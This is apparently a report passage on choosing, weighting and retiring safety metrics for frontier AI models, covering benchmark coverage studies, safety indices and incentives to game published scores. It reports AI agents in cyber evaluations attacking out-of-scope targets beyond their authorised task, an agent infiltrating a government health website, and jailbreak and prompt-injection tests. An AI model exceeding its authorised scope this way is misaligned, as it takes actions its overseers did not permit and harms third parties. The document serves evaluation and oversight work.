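The automatic labels also have problems. Gemini labeled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, which would be very odd for an academic exam. It gave the hallucination label to exactly as many of the exam's questions, so it may have attached the two labels together. These doubtful labels supply more than half of the CBRN share. Gemini also labeled 6,649 MMLU questions as testing the processing of several kinds of media, though most of them only describe an image in words. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge this second error.

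The kappa values don't show how well Gemini finds rare topics. If 17 of the 194,955 questions concern CBRN capabilities, there was only about a 5% chance that the experts' sample included any of them. The main finding still holds because the gaps are so large. Even if Gemini had missed nine out of ten CBRN questions, the true count would be 170, still less than 0.1% of all questions.

A more serious limit is that the study counts only questions in public benchmarks. Companies also run private and specialised tests, as Prandi and colleagues acknowledge. The Astra card, from a year later, has several metrics on loss of control. The study is therefore better evidence of what outsiders can learn from public benchmarks than of what model reports contain.

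### A smaller set that starts from the risks

Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, worked in the opposite direction. They built EuroSafeAI's Systemic Risk Index, published in September, by linking public benchmarks to specific harms and those harms to the Code's four risks, then keeping the benchmarks that seemed to give the clearest evidence for each. The index has only 1,188 items, from 19 benchmarks. The researchers tested 18 models on each item in its original form, in reworded or otherwise altered forms, and inside a simulated workplace.

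All four risks now have a score, which is a clear improvement on the six benchmarks that Prandi and colleagues studied. Coverage is still uneven, as Emmerson and colleagues admit. Two AI graders both scored 6,605 responses on manipulation but only 550 on loss of control. (Fixed rules scored some other responses, so these counts are only a rough guide to the balance.)

The index also covers the rows of the grid much better than the columns. Its items mostly test how a model responds to harmful or tempting requests. It measures capability with a single general intelligence score, which users can weight as they like, so a model unusually skilled in virology would be rated no worse than an equally intelligent model without that skill. The index includes no uplift studies or incident records.

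Readers may not notice these limits. The researchers asked 21 people to explore the dashboard and then fill in a questionnaire. Twenty felt they understood what a score represented, but only 10 felt they understood what it did not represent. The group was a small convenience sample, and the questionnaire measured only how well people thought they understood. The gap is still worrying, because a casual reader who sees a complete-looking row of four grades has no reason to ask what is missing.

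### How one index chose 37 indicators

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies on their safety practices, so most of its indicators cover what a company does, such as whether it runs uplift trials or protects whistleblowers. Relatively few are results from tests of a model. The institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition so that readers could follow each company over time, and added two.

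| Domain | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Dangerous-capability tests, uplift trials, outside testing |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, user privacy, watermarking |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Identifying, analysing and treating risks |
| Existential safety | 4 | Strategy, internal monitoring, technical research |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, whistleblowing |
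| Information sharing | 10 | Published system prompts, incident reporting, policy positions |

The domains are similar to those covered by the EU Code and the G7's reporting scheme, except for existential safety. The leading governance frameworks don't explicitly ask for a strategy on existential safety, but the institute included it because prominent researchers regard such planning as urgent.

Both new indicators are under current harms. The institute added one, on how a company responds when its products cause or allegedly cause serious harm, because wrongful-death lawsuits against AI companies had multiplied. It added the other, on military use, because several companies that had once banned military applications, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had reversed those bans by 2026. If the institute had frozen its indicators in 2024 to keep results comparable, they would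 have missed both changes.

Adding indicators to an index usually changes how much the others count. The institute's seven reviewers grade each company by domain, weighting the indicators as they see fit, and the overall score is the average of the six domain scores. An average indicator in a domain of four therefore accounts for 1/24 of the overall score (about 4%), while one in a domain of ten accounts for 1/60 (less than 2%). The two new indicators made the other seven in their domain count for less, but they didn't give current harms more weight than existential safety.

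The institute lists serious limitations. It depends mostly on what companies disclose and can't verify their claims, so it often can't tell poor practice from poor disclosure. It chose indicators on which it could find meaningful differences between companies, which excludes important matters such as how much a company invests in protecting its model weights from theft. It also thinks it probably understates current harm, because it relies on benchmarks and documented incidents, which leave out effects on education and people's ability to think for themselves.

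The same bias affected the first national report on health-care quality. The institute handles this bias better than most by saying what it couldn't assess. But its grades are much more prominent than its list of limitations, and companies have little reason to disclose more about a subject that has no indicator.

### Longer without being wider

Two metrics are redundant to the extent that one predicts the other. We can check this using the results that Emmerson and colleagues published for their 18 models. Scores on the original items correlate at about 0.99 with scores on the altered versions and at about 0.89 with scores in the simulated workplaces. Without the two Mistral models, which scored far below the rest, the first correlation hardly changes and the second falls to about 0.83.

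For ranking models, the altered items add almost nothing to the originals, but the simulated workplaces add a fair amount. Qwen 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol look equally safe on the original items, where they scored 81 and 80, but they scored 64 and 88 in the simulated workplaces.

If k metrics all have a correlation of r with each other, they distinguish between models about as well as

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

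independent ones. Ten metrics with correlations of 0.9 are therefore worth about 10 / 9.1 = 1.1 metrics. With correlations of 0.3, they are worth about 2.7. A developer that adds nine close variants of its best refusal test gets a much longer report and almost no wider one.

However, a metric that is redundant for ranking models may still be useful in other ways. Emmerson and colleagues scored each item by the model's worst response across the altered versions and simulated workplaces, instead of its average. Scores fell by 14 to 37 points, so the extra versions do reveal how badly a model can behave on some forms of a request. Two metrics can also agree for years and then diverge, perhaps because developers have trained on one of them. Developers should probably keep a second metric for a severe risk even if it has agreed with the first so far, but they could report both on one line.

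### The metric that came after the incident

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly attacked systems outside the task they had been given. The Hugging Face incident is the best known case. In another, the UK AI Security Institute asked GPT-5.6 Sol to attack a simulated network. OpenAI says the institute had turned off the model's cyber classifiers and given it live internet access to download tools. The instructions named the systems in scope and several out of scope, but did not explain how the model could use the internet. Sol took two unsanctioned actions, and the institute considers the missing instruction a possible cause.

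Earlier lists of metrics might not have given any warning. The reports on 2025 models that the Future of Life Institute compared included tests for deception, hidden goals, sandbagging and self-preservation, but the comparison lists no measure of how often an agent with a legitimate task goes beyond its authorised targets. That omission matters because the agents don't seem to have needed a hidden goal. According to SecurityBrief UK, the UK institute attributed the behaviour to an agent persistently pursuing its assigned objective.

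By the summer, OpenAI had a related metric. Its system card for GPT-5.6 reports that the model went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. The increase was an accurate warning, but the low rate on coding tasks was a poor guide to what a model would do when its task was hacking.

A coverage table would not have solved this problem, because the cell for loss of control and propensity already contained several results. The table can show that a cell is empty, but not that a filled cell lacks the metric that will turn out to matter. Incident records help because they don't depend on anyone having thought of the right test. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity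 evaluations.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. The launch post *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and Astra in none. By October 7, the table of contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) had separate entries for obeying restrictions and respecting warnings.

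The two models rank in the opposite order in the UK institute's later figures. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests were entirely simulated, and OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off.

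Both results could be correct. OpenAI's test counts whether a model goes out of scope at all, while the institute's figures count completed attacks, which require skill as well as willingness. Suppose Sol attempted an attack in 60% of runs and succeeded in a tenth of those, while Astra attempted one in 40% and succeeded in three-quarters of those. Sol would complete attacks in 6% of runs and Astra in 30%, although Astra tried less often. The tests also used different situations, and within a week of release OpenAI added a note to the Astra card saying that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. One metric isn't enough to cover a behaviour this new and serious.

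### Breadth against length

If every incident adds a metric and nobody removes any, model reports will become too long to read. Reviewers already disagree about the right length, and the same reviewer can favor different lengths at different times. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi contrasts OpenAI's card with the "giant doorstops" that Anthropic publishes, and finds OpenAI's stingy by comparison. But in a review of the GPT-6.2 card, thezvi tries to skip the many results that must be included in case something goes wrong but look just as expected. Most other readers will skip far more than someone who reviews these documents regularly.

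A long list also makes each result less reliable. If a developer divides 8,000 test runs evenly between 20 metrics and sees no failures, it can rule out failure rates above about 0.75% on each. With 80 metrics, it can rule out only rates above about 3%. False alarms also become more common. If a developer compares two equally safe models on 40 independent metrics, there is a 1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87% chance that at least one will show a difference at the usual 5% level. The developer could then choose which differences to put in its summary.

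The best argument for a long list is that nobody knows in advance which result will matter. The finding that GPT-5.6 went beyond users' intent more often than its predecessor might have seemed minor to anyone trying to shorten the card. Outside researchers can also search a long report for patterns the developer missed.

Developers can keep most of this benefit by separating the summary from the full results. The summary would be a coverage table with one row for each risk, the one or two most informative metrics in each cell, and a reason wherever a cell is empty. A one-line entry such as "Manipulation: no capability test, because we do not track this risk" gives critics something definite to dispute. The complete results would follow for the few people who need them. This format would keep forty metrics on two risks from looking like a complete set, though it would not show which tests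 the developer should pay for.

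## Combining the criteria: a worked selection

Suppose a developer wants one metric for whether its new model could help novices make a pathogen. It has three candidates, and a panel has scored each from 1 to 5 on relevance, soundness and feasibility. (All the scores and costs in this developer's selection are illustrative.)

The first candidate is a set of written troubleshooting questions, which is quick to run but predicts poorly what novices achieve in the lab. The second is an uplift trial, which measures the risk most directly but would finish long after launch. The third gives the model long research tasks, such as planning and debugging a multi-week experiment, and has experts grade the results. These tasks are closer to real work than the questions, but graders will sometimes disagree and each task takes expert time.

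| Metric | Relevance | Soundness | Feasibility | Sum | Sum with feasibility doubled | Sum with soundness doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | 3 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 12 |
| Uplift trial | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 14 |
| Expert-graded long tasks | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 13 | 13 |

### Weighted sums and floors

With equal weights, the three metrics tie at 10. Doubling the weight on feasibility puts the question set first, and doubling the weight on soundness puts the trial first. The question set ranks first whenever feasibility gets more than a third of the total weight, and the trial ranks first whenever it gets less. A manager who gives feasibility 40% and a scientist who gives it 30% would both sound reasonable but would choose different metrics.

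No set of weights puts the long tasks first, because their score on every criterion is exactly halfway between the other two, so their weighted total is always halfway too. A weighted sum can't rank a balanced candidate like this above both of the more uneven ones, even if it's the only one without a serious defect.

With floors, or minimum scores, of 3 for soundness and 2 for feasibility, the question set fails on soundness, the trial fails on feasibility, and only the long tasks remain. To set the soundness floor, the developer has to say how low a score is too low, which is probably easier to answer honestly than how many points of feasibility are worth one point of soundness.

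Floors also depend on judgment, and a small change in a score or a floor can change which metric is selected. If the panel had given the question set a 3 for soundness, it would have passed both floors and beaten the long tasks by 11 to 10. If the soundness floor were 4, only the trial would pass it, and the trial is infeasible, so the developer would have no metric.

The two floors should also have different consequences. A metric that fails on soundness shouldn't support a claim about the risk until someone fixes it, but one that fails on feasibility may still be the best choice for an organization with more money or time. If several companies shared the cost of the trial and its feasibility score rose to 2, it would pass both floors and rank first with a score of 11. So the developer should put the trial on a list of studies to fund.

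Multiplying the scores is a compromise between sums and floors, because a low score on any criterion lowers the whole product. The products are 30 for the question set, 20 for the trial and 36 for the long tasks, so the long tasks come first without a floor. But raising the trial's feasibility from 1 to 2 would double its product to 40 and put it first. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which ranks countries, had this problem when it tested different ways of combining its scores. Its rankings were most sensitive when it used geometric averages, which are based on products, mostly because many scores were zero or very low.

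Health-care committees usually combine must-pass criteria with looser judgment. Oregon's Health Plan Quality Metrics Committee has more must-pass criteria than the National Quality Forum. Its *Criteria for Measure Selection* (2018) lists five, plus ten others of which a measure needs to meet only "some", without saying how many. Evidence that the measured care achieves its goal is among the ten. The must-pass criterion on evidence is much weaker than the Forum's and requires only that nobody has shown the care to be harmful or ineffective. Another must-pass criterion, required by statute, is that the measure can be used for at least three years, which few tests of frontier models would meet.

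### Spending a fixed budget

The developer also has to cover other risks. Suppose it has a budget of 10 units for the whole set. The panel now gives each candidate a single score out of 10. Assume for now that the biology questions have passed the soundness floor.

| Candidate | Risk area | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology long tasks | Biology | 9 | 4 |
| Biology questions | Biology | 8 | 3 |
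| Cyber range (a simulated network to attack) | Cyber offence | 8 | 3 |
| Loss-of-control test | Loss of control | 6 | 3 |

All four would cost 13, so the developer can afford at most three. It has four ways to choose them.

| Set | Cost | Total score | Risk areas covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long tasks, biology questions, cyber range | 10 | 25 | 2 |
| Long tasks, biology questions, loss-of-control test | 10 | 23 | 2 |
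| Long tasks, cyber range, loss-of-control test | 10 | 23 | 3 |
| Biology questions, cyber range, loss-of-control test | 9 | 22 | 3 |

Picking the highest scores gives the first set, which has two biology metrics and none on loss of control. A developer can instead cover all three areas with 9 units, but loses 3 points. It could use the last unit to replace the biology questions with the long tasks, which recovers one point, or to do something the scores don't measure, such as checking a grader against experts.

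The loss of 2 or 3 points may not be real, because adding up the scores assumes that the second biology metric is worth as much as it would be alone. The long tasks and the questions may give readers some of the same information. If this overlap is worth more than 2 of the questions' 8 points, the first set is worth less than 23, and the third set is better even by total score. In that case, a realistic estimate of overlap can replace a separate rule about coverage.

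Overlap like this is common in public rankings. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) analysed the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged six capability benchmarks for 4,576 mostly older models. Two of the six ranked the models almost identically (correlation 0.96), so the average counted nearly the same information twice. Removing one of the two moved the leading model down to fourth.

Suppose that the biology questions fail the soundness floor, as they did in the first selection. The other three candidates together cost exactly 10 and cover all three areas, so picking by score and picking for coverage lead to the same set.

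The developer also has no budget left over. If the long tasks need a second expert grader and their cost rises from 4 to 5, the set costs 11 and the developer has to drop one area. To choose which, it should ask which gap would do the most harm and whether an outside evaluator already tests one of the areas well. It shouldn't drop the loss-of-control test just because doing so would keep the total score highest. The area it drops should appear in the coverage table as an empty cell with a reason.

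The biology questions cost only 3 and would fit the budget, so the developer will be tempted to readmit them. It could still publish them with a warning label. But if it lowers the soundness floor because it has run out of money, it is again letting feasibility make up for poor soundness, which the floor was supposed to prevent. Setting the floors before anyone knows the costs would make it harder to lower them quietly.

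### How SaferAI set 65 weights

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used weighting on a large scale in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, where they scored twelve companies' safety policies for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. They sorted 65 criteria into four dimensions (risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance), each worth 25% of the total. Within each dimension, they weighted the criteria by their own judgment of how important each one is for managing risk.

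A criterion's share of the total is its own weight multiplied by the weights of the categories above it. Covering the known risks well counts for half of a category that makes up 40% of risk identification, which is 25% of the total, so its share is 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 5%. Consulting the public or regulators about how much risk to accept has a share of 0.25 × 0.35 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9%. Most readers would not guess from the final scores that the first criterion counts nearly six times as much as the second, and some might think the second deserves more weight.

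Because the study publishes the score for each dimension, anyone can try other weights.

| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis | Risk treatment | Governance | Overall | Average without governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% | 20% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% | 23% |
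| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% | 23% |

If the other three dimensions keep equal weights, Anthropic leads OpenAI only when governance has more than about 19% of the weight. Without governance, the Abu Dhabi company G42 would fall from third to fifth. The main finding, that no company scores above 50% overall, holds under any weighting because no company scored above 50% in any dimension.

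The choice of what to score can matter more than the weights. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead. Reweighting their four dimensions could not produce that gap. Even if only risk treatment counted, Google DeepMind would score 27% and Meta 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on explicit written commitments, while other scorecards also count things like safety research. Sha and Zhao also found that the choice of benchmarks affected the ranking on their leaderboard more than the weights did.

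### Who should score

In 2010 the Institute of Medicine recommended that a separate panel choose the measures for America's national reports on health-care quality. The officials who had been choosing them found it hard to retire any measure, because each one had advocates inside or outside the health department. The panel would have about 10 to 15 members, including experts in measure design, data collection, economics and ethics. The Institute wanted the members to reflect the views of both patients and providers, and thought it would be useful to include someone who had worked on quality in another field.

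A similar panel for a model report might have biologists and security experts to judge relevance, and statisticians and test designers to judge soundness. It would also need people who use the reports, such as a regulator's staff or a business customer. Only the developer knows what a test would cost and how long it would take. Its staff should supply those figures but not have the deciding vote on soundness, because they gain from a convenient metric.

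Smaller panels can work too. In *An evidence-based, structured, expert approach to selecting essential indicators of primary care*, a panel of nine clinicians, hospital leaders and policymakers chose 16 indicators from 44 existing ones in guided sessions. They ranked the indicators using functions they had drawn up to express how valuable different levels of performance would be. For AI metrics, a function like this could give more weight to an increase from 1 to 2 on soundness than to an increase from 4 to 5. The two increases would count equally in a plain sum.

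Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in a small field. SaferAI had contributed to the process of writing G42's policy, which then came third of twelve. The study discloses this and publishes the reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether the scorers were too generous to G42.

### Recording disagreement

Scorers who meet before writing down their scores tend to agree with whoever speaks first or most confidently. They should score alone, discuss, then score again, and keep both sets of scores. If five panel members give the question set 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3 for soundness, the median is 2 and it falls below the floor. But the two who gave it 3 would have kept it and, with equal weights, preferred it to the long tasks. Reporting that it failed by three votes to two is much more useful than reporting only that it failed, because readers can see that better evidence about the question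 set could change the selection.

Neither of the two best-known scorecards reports how much its scorers disagreed. Stelling and colleagues had one researcher score three of the dimensions and another score governance. Two more reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until disagreements were minimal. The Future of Life Institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential and publishes only the averages. A C could mean that every reviewer gave the company a C, or that some gave it an A and others an F. Confidentiality may help reviewers be frank about companies they have to deal with, but the institute could publish the range of grades without names.

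Scorers should also publish their reasons. The Institute of Medicine wanted the public rationale for each choice to explain how limits on data or money had affected it. Readers could then tell whether an uplift trial was left out because it was unsound or because it was expensive, and funders would know which measures to develop next.

Publishing detailed scores also lets readers find mistakes. The main text of the SaferAI study ranks OpenAI first in risk analysis, with 28% to Meta's 27%. The detailed table in its appendix gives Meta 30% and OpenAI 25%, and those figures roughly follow from the table's weights and partial scores. The discrepancy hardly affects the overall scores, but it reverses the order of the two companies in risk analysis. Readers could not have noticed it if the study had published only the twelve totals.

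### One grade for a whole model

A single overall grade for a model depends on weights in the same way, and most readers never see them. Sha and Zhao tried 10,000 random sets of weights on the leaderboard's six benchmarks. The top model changed in 38% of trials, and 23 different models came first at least once. The model that led with equal weights ranked 441st of 4,576 on the mathematics benchmark. These are capability scores, but the same problem applies to an average of safety scores. A customer who mostly cares about one risk could make a bad choice by picking the overall winner.

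How much a reader loses depends on how closely the components agree. If a grade combines two standardised scores that have a correlation of r with each other, Sha and Zhao prove that no choice of positive weights can give it a correlation with both of more than

√((1 + r) / 2)

The limit is 0.99 for the two nearly identical benchmarks (r = 0.96), 0.71 for unrelated scores, and only 0.5 when r is −0.5. In that last case, the grade would be a poor guide to at least one of the scores. Negative correlations are plausible in safety because a more cautious model tends to block more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. An overall grade therefore represents its components best when they have a strong positive correlation, but readers could then rely on just one of them.

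Changing the weights sometimes has little effect on the ranking. *StoreBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that run a store, gives 70% of the weight to business results, 20% to reliability and 10% to continuity. Its top four models and its last-placed model kept their positions when the weights changed to 50%, 40% and 10%, and when only business results counted. This may be because the reliability scores implied by the published figures rank the top three models in the same order as the business results do.

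Anyone who publishes an overall grade can run this check in minutes, and should report which parts of the ranking hold up. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), which tests how far prompts change the register models write in, is a good example. It reports that the same four models rank highest under every combined scoring rule tested, but that the order of the top three depends on the weights, so readers know to treat those three as tied.

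Turning the scores into letters loses more information. In the Future of Life Institute's July index, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have the same letter grade in five of the six domains, and Alibaba Cloud has a better grade in the sixth. Z.ai still ranks higher overall, by 0.88 to 0.87, presumably because of score differences within the same letter grade.

An average can also hide a failure that a minimum score for each component would reveal. Anthropic has the best overall grade in the index, a C+, which combines a B+ for information sharing with a D+ for existential safety. If the institute required at least a C- in every domain, all nine companies would fail, because none got more than a D+ for existential safety. A model could likewise get a good overall grade with excellent scores on biology and hacking but a bad one on loss of control. Publishing the lowest component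 score next to the grade would add one line and prevent the worst misreadings.

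## Who keeps the list, and what publication does to a metric

Once a developer publishes a safety metric, customers, journalists and regulators compare it with other companies' numbers. The developer then gains from a better number even if its model is no safer. It can train the model to score well on the test, or report whichever version of the result looks best. It can also skip tests that it suspects would find something bad.

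### Training towards the number

Training towards a published test can be useful when the test consists of real threats. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) announces a ranking of four leading models, which the nonprofit attacked under identical conditions using publicly documented jailbreak techniques. FAR.AI found hundreds of attacks that unlocked most of the harmful requests in a whole risk area for two of the models, and none for the other two. It also published a minimal standard that defines attacks a frontier model should withstand. A developer that trained its model to resist exactly those attacks would be doing what FAR.AI wants, because real attackers can look them up. But the model's score would then be weak evidence of how well it resists unpublished attacks.

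Most safety tests cover only a sample of the behavior they are meant to measure, so a model's score becomes unreliable if the model was trained on the published prompts. Held-out tasks, which the developer has never seen, can reveal this problem. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety test results, keeps its benchmark items private for this reason.

Repeated use of held-out tasks can inflate scores, even if nobody leaks the tasks. Suppose a developer sends 20 versions of a model to an outside tester, who scores each on 400 private prompts and returns only the score. If every version has a true refusal rate of 88%, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the best of the 20 will typically score about 91%. A developer that releases that version will publish a score about 3 points too high without having seen any of the prompts. The tester can limit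 how many versions a developer may submit, or score the chosen version again on fresh prompts.

### Reporting the favourable version

A developer can mislead readers by choosing which accurate numbers to publish. MLCommons, an industry consortium, gave 39 AI systems both a safety rating and a score for resistance to jailbreaks. Every system did worse under jailbreak attempts, so a developer free to choose would look better by publishing only the safety rating.

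A developer can also choose how many attempts a metric covers. In Gray Swan's test of safeguards against chemical misuse, GPT-6.2 Astra has a 1.4% chance of failing on a single attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 15 would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.986¹⁵). For prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, Gray Swan counts success within 15 attempts. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives a rate of 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon on that test. A reader comparing the two rates might think the two companies' protections were about equally strong, but the rates measure different risks over different numbers of attempts.

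The remedy is to settle the specification, including the details that the STREAM standard asks developers to disclose afterwards, before anyone sees a result. The specification should also cover publication. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent checks on AI companies, points out that public information rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. Developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication even when they give outsiders access to confidential information. An evaluator can protect itself by getting the developer to agree in advance that the results will be published whatever they are.

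### Avoiding the test

Tests that a developer chose not to run are hard to document, but the incentive to skip them is easy to calculate. Suppose a test has a 30% chance of finding a serious problem. Publishing the problem would cost the developer 10 units in delays and lost sales, and publishing a clean result would gain it 1 unit. The developer's best choice depends on the rule it faces.

| Rule | Expected gain from testing | Gain from not testing | What a purely commercial developer does |
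|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 0 | Tests, and publishes only a clean result |
| Must report every test it runs | 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3 | 0 | Doesn't test |
| Must report every test, and regulators treat an untested risk as a failed test | −2.3 | −10 | Tests and reports |

A duty to report can therefore backfire if the developer remains free not to test. If it skips a test, outsiders lose even the occasional clean result, and the company loses a private warning it could have used to fix the model. Real companies also care about harm and their reputation, so many would test anyway. Still, a duty to report works best alongside a list of tests that every developer has to run, or a rule that treats an untested risk as present. OpenAI voluntarily follows a version of the second approach when it applies its High safeguards as a precaution. California's law requires large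 developers to publish the results of their risk assessments but lets them choose the tests, so they still have much of the incentive to avoid a worrying test.

Governments can also take the choice of tests away from companies by requiring independent evaluation. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), Australia announced on November 10 that it would legislate to require frontier AI companies to allow such evaluation and to notify the government of incidents rapidly. On the same day, it released recommendations from a review of how an OpenAI agent had infiltrated a government health website, which it thought OpenAI had disclosed inadequately. Incident reports are valuable because a company can't avoid them by leaving out a test. The Australian plan still has no draft bill, start date or thresholds.

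### When to retire a metric

SWE-bench Verified was for some time a standard test of coding ability. It has 500 problems from real software projects, and a program checks whether each solution works. OpenAI dropped it in February 2026 after an audit. According to Epoch AI and The Decoder, the company found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. In July, OpenAI also withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark.

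The two faults make each other worse. A model that solves one of the 82 problems in its own way may fail, while one that remembers the original solution will pass, so a higher score among the best models may reflect memory more than skill.

People who choose safety metrics can learn from these capability tests. Scoring errors are probably harder to find in safety tests, because a grader has to judge whether an answer about self-harm, for example, was good enough, whereas a coding test can at least run the model's solution.

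The audit was also one-sided, since OpenAI looked for errors among the problems that models often failed. This is a sensible way to find tests that reject correct solutions, but it will miss most tests that accept wrong ones. The same method could make a safety metric misleading. Suppose a grader flags 40 of 1,000 answers as harmful, a rate of 4%. The developer's staff reread those 40, clear 15, and report a rate of 2.5%. If the grader also missed 20 harmful answers among the other 960, the true rate is 4.5%, which is closer to the original figure than to the reported one.

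A test is saturated when every new model passes it, which makes it irrelevant to many decisions. Developers can stop running a saturated capability test, because later models will almost certainly pass it too. Safety scores can get worse, though, because new training may weaken a model's refusals or change how it behaves as an agent. Developers should therefore keep running a saturated refusal test to catch regressions, but move it out of the headline results.

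A list of metrics needs rules for retirement because outsiders can't otherwise tell whether a developer dropped a metric because it was no longer useful or because the results were embarrassing. The rules could require a review when auditors find that more than 5% of the items are faulty, or when models score at least 5 points higher on public items than on private ones. (Both thresholds are only examples.) Someone other than the developer whose score is at stake should decide. The old results should stay public, with a note about the retirement. Scale AI labelled *Adversarial Robustness*, its ranking based on 1,000 prompts designed to trigger harmful responses, deprecated as of January 2025 but left up its explanation of the method.

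Replacing a metric breaks the comparison with earlier models unless at least one model is run on both the old and new tests. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 6% of prompts on an old test, and its successor does so for 14% on a harder replacement. A reader who sees only those figures will conclude that safety has got worse. If the developer also ran the older model on the replacement and got 20%, the reader can see that the successor is safer. If OpenAI retires the two biology tests it suspects are near saturation, it could run the replacements on Astra as well as on later models. Developers have to run these comparisons while the older model is still available.

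How long to keep a flawed metric depends on the decision it informs. An old test with stable flaws can still be used to compare a new model with the last one. But if the test gives the wrong answer about whether a model needs stronger safeguards, it should stop counting towards that decision at once, even if that leaves an empty cell in the report until someone builds a replacement.

### Who could keep the list

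In American health care, a nonprofit outside the health plans maintains HEDIS. Nobody has the same authority over metrics for frontier AI models, but four kinds of organisation could take on the job.

| Keeper | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer | Knows the model and can replace a faulty test quickly | Can drop a metric that makes its model look bad |
| Industry body | Can give several companies one specification | Members may prefer metrics that suit them or burden newcomers |
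| Government | Can compel companies to test and report | May lack technical staff, or keep its tests secret so that outsiders can't find mistakes |
| Independent evaluators | Can compare companies and publish unwelcome results | Often depend on the companies for access or income |

The most ambitious industry plan is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), proposed by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. It had not launched by late September 2026, although reports have conflicted on whether it already exists. OpenAI said on September 15 that the companies were working on creating a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without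 government oversight. On September 28, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) still described it as a plan, modeled on FINRA, the body through which the American securities industry regulates its own brokers.

李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's report, gives more detail about what SAFA might do. SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. It would also set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself or how to divide the work with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Some members thought the center lacked the resources to test frontier models adequately.

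The benchmarks for deciding who needs evaluation may matter more than any other metric SAFA writes, because they determine who bears the costs. The planners don't expect the first round to include Meta or many developers of open models, but the rules could cover them later. 李 reports a worry that these companies would then face standards they had little part in writing.

The Frontier Model Forum, which already exists, has a narrower project. It has drafted a common rating for the severity of jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, so that teams at different companies can agree on which to fix first. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the Forum is taking comments until December 21, 2026, and advises people not to rely on the rating before then. The comment period lets outsiders point out faults before companies start publishing ratings,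 but the Forum decides which comments to accept. The draft compares a jailbreak with what attackers can already do by other means. This suits a team deciding what to fix this week, but the same rating could describe a much more dangerous jailbreak in 2028 than in 2026.

Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on December 1, 2026. The tracker has 78 reports on individual models. Gray Swan writes the benchmarks, runs new releases on them and promises to publish every result. It also keeps a public log of changes and has a procedure for reporting errors, both of which a good list needs. Coverage is uneven, though. By early December, GPT-6.2 Astra had 16 results and Google's Gemini 4 Neon had eight, so readers could compare the two on at most eight tests.

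Gray Swan also has commercial ties to companies it ranks. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Gray Swan helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their models before release. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for its autumn contest. In 2025, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, was also leading OpenAI's safety committee, which could request delays to model releases (Fortune, 2025).

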